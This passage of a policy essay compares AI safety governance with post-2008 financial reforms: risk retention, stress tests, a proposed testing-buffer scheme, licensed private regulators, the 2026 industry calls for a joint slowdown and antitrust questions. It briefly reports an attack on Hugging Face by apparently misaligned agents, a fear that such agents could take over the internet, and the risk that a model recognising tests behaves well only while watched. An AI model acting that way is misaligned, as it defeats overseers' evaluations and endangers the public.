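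Developers may also arrange their work to stay below a legal threshold, as lenders did when they kept interest rates below the one in the 1994 act. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods become more efficient, a model with the same dangerous abilities may need less computing. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions each year, which should help if the legislature acts on them.

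The third premise of the argument from competition, that regulators do not keep the standard from falling, is therefore only partly true of AI. It is largely true of pause commitments in the United States, where developers can still rewrite them, but less true in Europe, where the law requires the makers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks. The size of this difference will depend on whether the European Commission is willing to impose fines.

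### Rivalry between countries

American mortgage regulators did not have to worry that a stricter rule would drive borrowers to lenders outside US jurisdiction. A family in Ohio could not get a mortgage from a lender in Shanghai that ignored Ohio's laws, and foreign banks such as HSBC lent to Americans through companies subject to US rules. If every American lender had asked for proof of income, some people would have bought cheaper houses or kept renting, but no other country would have gained a strategic advantage.

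AI models cross borders much more easily than mortgages do. A customer can use a foreign company's model over the internet or download its weights if they are published. Governments also expect AI to affect military power. The Action Plan's full title is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and officials who think of AI this way will count any delay at an American developer as a gain for China. This gives governments a reason to retreat from regulation that mortgage regulators lacked, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues.

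The United States withdrew its order because it wanted American companies to move faster than a rival, not because the rival had lowered its standards. Since 2023, China had required companies to register many public AI services and submit them to security assessments. Those rules were largely concerned with content and political control, but they were binding. If competition was the reason for the withdrawal, the United States might have withdrawn the order even if China had passed a strict safety law.

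Foreign rules can also raise standards at home. The SEC set up its programme for investment banks in 2004 because the European Union demanded that they have a single supervisor, although the SEC's supervision proved weak. The EU AI Act could have a similar effect on American developers, because it applies to models they offer in Europe. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a developer may prefer to apply the same tests and safeguards everywhere. It could also withhold a model from Europe, and the longer the required safety work delays a release, the more reason it has to do so.

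Rivalry between countries weakens only some safeguards. A US government that fears China will want American companies to stop Chinese hackers from stealing their model weights, since a theft would reduce the American lead. It may be much less willing to support a pause, because even a pause that works perfectly gives up some of that lead.

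## Remedies adopted after 2008 and whether they would work for AI

The mortgage record only partly supports the view that only a rule binding every AI developer can protect safety commitments. Regulators could have stopped lenders from undercutting one another before 2008 by holding mortgage standards in place, but lax lending ended before any new rule took effect.

### How lax lending ended

American lenders made $93 billion of subprime loans in the first quarter of 2007 and $14 billion in the fourth, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Borrowers with loans made in 2006 had begun to default within months, so investors stopped buying the bonds, and lenders that depended on selling loans could not make new ones. The Federal Reserve issued its rule on subprime lending in July 2008, and Congress passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010.

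Investors ended lax lending because they were losing money on it. An AI developer's investors would lose money if its customers left or a court ordered it to pay damages, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be investors in the company. A collapse in AI investment would also slow developers, but it would hurt careful companies as much as careless ones.

Unlike investors, a rule can keep a standard in place after people have forgotten the losses. Investors abandoned mortgage securities after the collapses of the 1880s and 1920s that Simkovic described, but later investors bought badly made loans again. The post-2008 reforms therefore matter most in the next boom.

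### The ability-to-repay rule

Since January 2014, American lenders have had to use documents such as tax returns to check that a borrower can probably afford a mortgage. They have to count the payments due after a low starting rate ends, so they can no longer approve a family for a 2/28 mortgage just because it can afford the first two years. A borrower whose lender broke the rule can claim damages, and can use the breach to reduce the debt in a foreclosure even if the lender has sold the loan. Loan buyers therefore have a reason to check that the lender complied.

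Most lenders limit this legal risk by making "qualified mortgages", which the law presumes to be affordable. The debt on a qualified mortgage can't grow, the term can't exceed 30 years, and the fees can't exceed a cap. At first, the borrower's debt payments also had to stay within 43 percent of income, unless Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal programme would accept the loan. Regulators later replaced that limit with one based on the loan's interest rate.

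In the matching condition, the rule mainly reduces ΔS, the business a firm loses by abstaining, because rivals can't lawfully offer the loans it refuses. The hypothetical lender that bore a tenth of its losses would have lost $500 million by abstaining. If a rule that bound its rivals cut that loss to $50 million, the lender would keep its standard, because abstaining would cost less than the $96 million expected cost of matching.

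DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, measured the effect of the 43 percent limit on large mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but lenders made about 15 percent fewer of them. Lending fell most at firms that relied on brokers and other third parties. However, the paper estimates that the same change in lending would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis, which suggests that regulators had chosen a poor measure of risk.

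The next housing boom was a better test of the rule as a whole. American house prices rose by about 40 percent between early 2020 and mid-2022, and loans without proof of income did not return to near their earlier scale. The rule probably helped, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also been under government control since 2008 and bought a large share of all mortgages, so lenders had less reason to compete for risky ones.

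The closest AI proposal is Amodei's November 2026 outline for federal legislation, which would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers can use AI to build better AI. If such a law also presumed that a model was safe once it passed a fixed list of tests, developers would probably run those tests and few others, much as lenders kept to qualified mortgages. The list of tests may also be out of date within months, whereas a list of mortgage features can stay useful for years.

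### Keeping part of the loss

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires firms that securitize loans to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. This raises s, the share of the loss that a firm bears, but the size of the increase depends on which 5 percent it keeps. In the $500 million pool from the start of this account, the milder case produced a loss of $25 million and the severe one a loss of $120 million:

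| What the issuer keeps | Its loss in the milder case | Its loss in the severe case |
|---|---|---|
| The $25 million that absorbs losses first | $25 million | $25 million |
| 5 percent of every class of bond | $1.25 million | $6 million |

The rule lets an issuer keep either the first-loss piece or 5 percent of everything. Keeping the first-loss piece gives the issuer a strong reason to prevent ordinary losses, but it has no further stake once losses exceed that piece. An issuer that keeps 5 percent of everything bears far less than the 52 percent share at which the hypothetical lender would stop matching its rivals.

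Evidence on the risk retention rule comes mainly from commercial property, because securities made up entirely of qualified mortgages are exempt. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2020) found that commercial mortgages became safer after the rule took effect. Borrowers had more income relative to their payments and borrowed less relative to the property's value, but they paid higher interest rates. Regulators first proposed to exempt only home loans with large down payments, but dropped this after lenders, builders and consumer groups objected. In 2018 a federal appeals court also exempted most of the funds that buy leveraged loans, the kind of lending Prince was talking about.

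The 5 percent risk-retention rule can't be applied directly to a harm such as an epidemic, so the nearest equivalents for AI developers are liability and compulsory insurance. The $500 billion company in the earlier example would take a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage for a gain of $6 billion. If the law made it buy $1 trillion of cover, an insurer that saw the added risk and charged a fair price for it would raise the premium by $10 billion, which is more than the company would gain. The company would also pay the increase immediately, so the delay before any disaster would matter less to its decision.

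Insurance would work only if insurers had their own money at stake, watched developers closely and charged more for bad practice. Developers would also have to be unable to switch to a less strict insurer, or insurers would compete by being lenient, as the rating agencies did. Trout suggests a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, designed to encourage a specialised insurer or one that the developers own jointly.

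Under a related arrangement in American nuclear power, if a reactor accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator must contribute. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar fund paid into by AI developers could pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack but not for trillions of dollars in damage, which the government would have to cover or leave unpaid.

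### Stress tests and capital buffers

Banks must now finance more of their lending with their owners' money, which also raises s. If the savings bank in the earlier example had started with $10 billion of its owners' money instead of $5 billion, the owners would have borne all of its $8 billion loss.

Stress tests address a different weakness, which is reliance on a firm's own estimates of the added chance of a loss (Δp) and its size (L). The Federal Reserve gives the largest banks a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and checks whether they would have enough capital left. A bank has to take the test even if it considers the scenario unlikely. Lehman's analysts, for example, thought a fall in house prices was unlikely.

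The first American stress test, in 2009, covered 19 banks and found that 10 of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, partly because of weaknesses in how the bank projected its losses, the same kind of failing that supervisors had noted in 2007. This time the bank could not raise its dividend until it had fixed the problem. But the tests cover only the dangers their designers think of. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, and the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 had not included a sharp rise in rates.

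Mehta has adapted these tools for the models that developers use inside their own companies, often before release. A developer would have to give a riskier model a larger "buffer" of testing, time and independent audits, and might also have to isolate it from networks or limit the tools it can use. Three measures would set the size of the buffer:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing used in training by one score for autonomy and another for reach, each between 0 and 1.
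- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. On Mehta's illustrative weights, 400 hours with full access to a model count for twice as much as 1,000 hours by equally independent testers who have only an ordinary user's access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

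Buffers would grow when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry and shrink in calmer periods. Mehta also proposes exercises that simulate events such as an insider stealing a model, to see how quickly people respond.

A buffer of testing makes an accident less likely but, unlike a bank's buffer of money, can't absorb the loss if one happens. It therefore affects Δp, and also ΔS if every leading developer has to have one. The accuracy of the measures matters much more than it does for banks, because nothing is left to limit the damage if they are wrong.

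The autonomy and reach scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a model has 100 units of computing, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, for a total of 40. If a rival then builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy score falls to 0.4 and its total to 20, although it is no less dangerous. A developer could therefore qualify for a smaller buffer because a rival had taken a bigger risk. The industry-wide adjustment would offset some of this, but fixed scales would avoid the problem. The robustness score has a different weakness, since a model that recognises tests could behave perfectly consistently during them but not elsewhere.

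Mehta acknowledges that the scheme would work only if governments wanted it, the leading developers complied, and the measures remained informative once companies had a reason to manipulate them. Banks manipulated their own risk models, and regulators responded by setting a minimum for the risk-weighted assets a bank must count. If a bank's model gives $60 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must now count at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI to guard against the same kind of manipulation.

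Bank supervisors can also rely on things that AI supervisors would lack: auditors who can check a bank's capital against its accounts, markets that constantly reprice its risk, and a central bank that can lend to it in an emergency. The two American agencies that Mehta suggests for the work have no power to demand reports on AI incidents. To answer the charge that the numbers would give false assurance, Mehta proposes treating them as provisional and testing them in a pilot. That is a sensible start, but it means regulators could not yet enforce the scheme as a standard.

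### Licensed private regulators

Governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand advanced AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that private regulators do much of the regulating. The government would license these regulators and, unlike under self-regulation, set the outcomes to be achieved, such as an acceptable level of risk. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcomes.

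Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners as warnings. A developer that chooses and pays its regulator could look for the most lenient one, as banks did with the agencies that rated their CDOs. The government is supposed to prevent this by supervising the private regulators. It could do so fairly well where failures are common, because it would notice if the drones of one regulator's clients kept crashing. Where catastrophes are rare, a lax regulator and a strict one might both go years without one.

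Someone other than the developer could assign the regulator, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study such a system for ratings of securitized loans. The SEC reported in 2012 but did not adopt the system, and issuers still generally choose and pay the rating agencies. That arrangement survived even though Congress had just seen the harm it could do, so lawmakers designing a market for AI regulators would do better to exclude it from the start.

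### The calls for a joint slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly asked for common limits. The most detailed request was Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

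His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

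Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, which is close to the argument behind the mortgage comparison.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress should be slower than it could be and that safety measures would be worth their considerable cost. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk had earlier suggested giving competitors a week or two to test each new model, because they have an incentive to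 keep one another honest. But competitors also have an incentive to delay a rival, so someone else would need to judge their objections. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's direction and had already proposed an industry-funded standards body. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, joined Zuckerberg in opposing a coordinated slowdown and said that market forces were enough.

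Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The difference is real, but Citigroup's supervisors had penalties available before 2008 and still did not stop its purchases of bad mortgages. Even without penalties, evaluators could help developers trust one another's restraint.

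President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight but creates no binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed it two weeks after Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that signing placed little burden on a company. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

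### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to limit what they sell usually break US antitrust law. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for a law or an exemption.

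The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement, because firms may lawfully react to what their rivals say in public. If there was one, the companies would find it hard to defend by arguing that competition erodes safety, though that argument may persuade a legislature. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they said, it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

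Regulators could also issue guidance instead of granting an exemption. They could say, for instance, that companies may share information about a dangerous flaw but may not agree on release dates. Guidance is easier to revise than an exemption and harder to abuse, but it does not stop customers from suing, so it would help least with a joint slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

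Chuck Prince had the same legal problem in 2007. He made his request to regulators as a question at a private dinner, weeks before the buyout market froze. The AI executives made theirs in public and before any comparable crash, so there is more time to act on it and the public can hold them to it. Amodei also committed Anthropic to one step regardless of what others did, while Prince made no such commitment. But like Prince, the AI executives kept competing while they waited.

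Bank regulators later did roughly what Prince had asked for. In March 2013 they issued guidance that discouraged banks from arranging loans for companies with very heavy debts. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the largest and most closely supervised banks cut back, but only after supervisors clarified the guidance. Much of the business moved to lenders that the guidance did not cover, and these lenders borrowed more from banks. So a common rule restrained the banks, but it may have done much less to reduce the danger to the financial system.

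### Objections to a common rule

A common rule can protect large firms from smaller competitors. Huamani and Chan reported a complaint from Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country agree on the standards and the speed limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on smaller firms. If audits cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend half.

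In reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the warnings are sincere. Amodei was discussing the risk of extinction in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules. It doesn't show that the rules they propose would be fair, since a sincere executive can prefer a rule that suits the company. Exempting small developers is a better answer to that concern. Mortgage regulators gave small lenders more freedom under the ability-to-repay rule if they kept the loans they made, and Mehta would similarly put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

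A rule can also lead every firm to make the same mistake. Before 2008, American capital rules required a bank to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. Banks therefore had a reason to buy the same bonds, and they lost money at the same time when the ratings proved wrong. In AI, a weak federal law could displace stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by letting states go further than the federal rule and by requiring regular reviews. Mortgage regulators replaced the 43 percent debt-to-income limit once its faults were clear.

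Firms may also move the activity out of a rule's reach. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues, 2018) found that lenders that take no deposits nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and attributed about 60 percent of that growth to heavier regulation of banks. Capital rules applied only to banks, so borrowers could get around them by going to another lender. But the ability-to-repay rule applied to loans from any lender, so these lenders had to check incomes too. An AI law would be harder to escape if it applied to any sufficiently capable model sold in a country, wherever the developer was based.

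That would still not cover models that developers keep for their own use or that another government builds for its army. Mehta thinks common standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would help a lot, even without worldwide agreement. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to see from outside how fast a developer is using AI to improve its own models.
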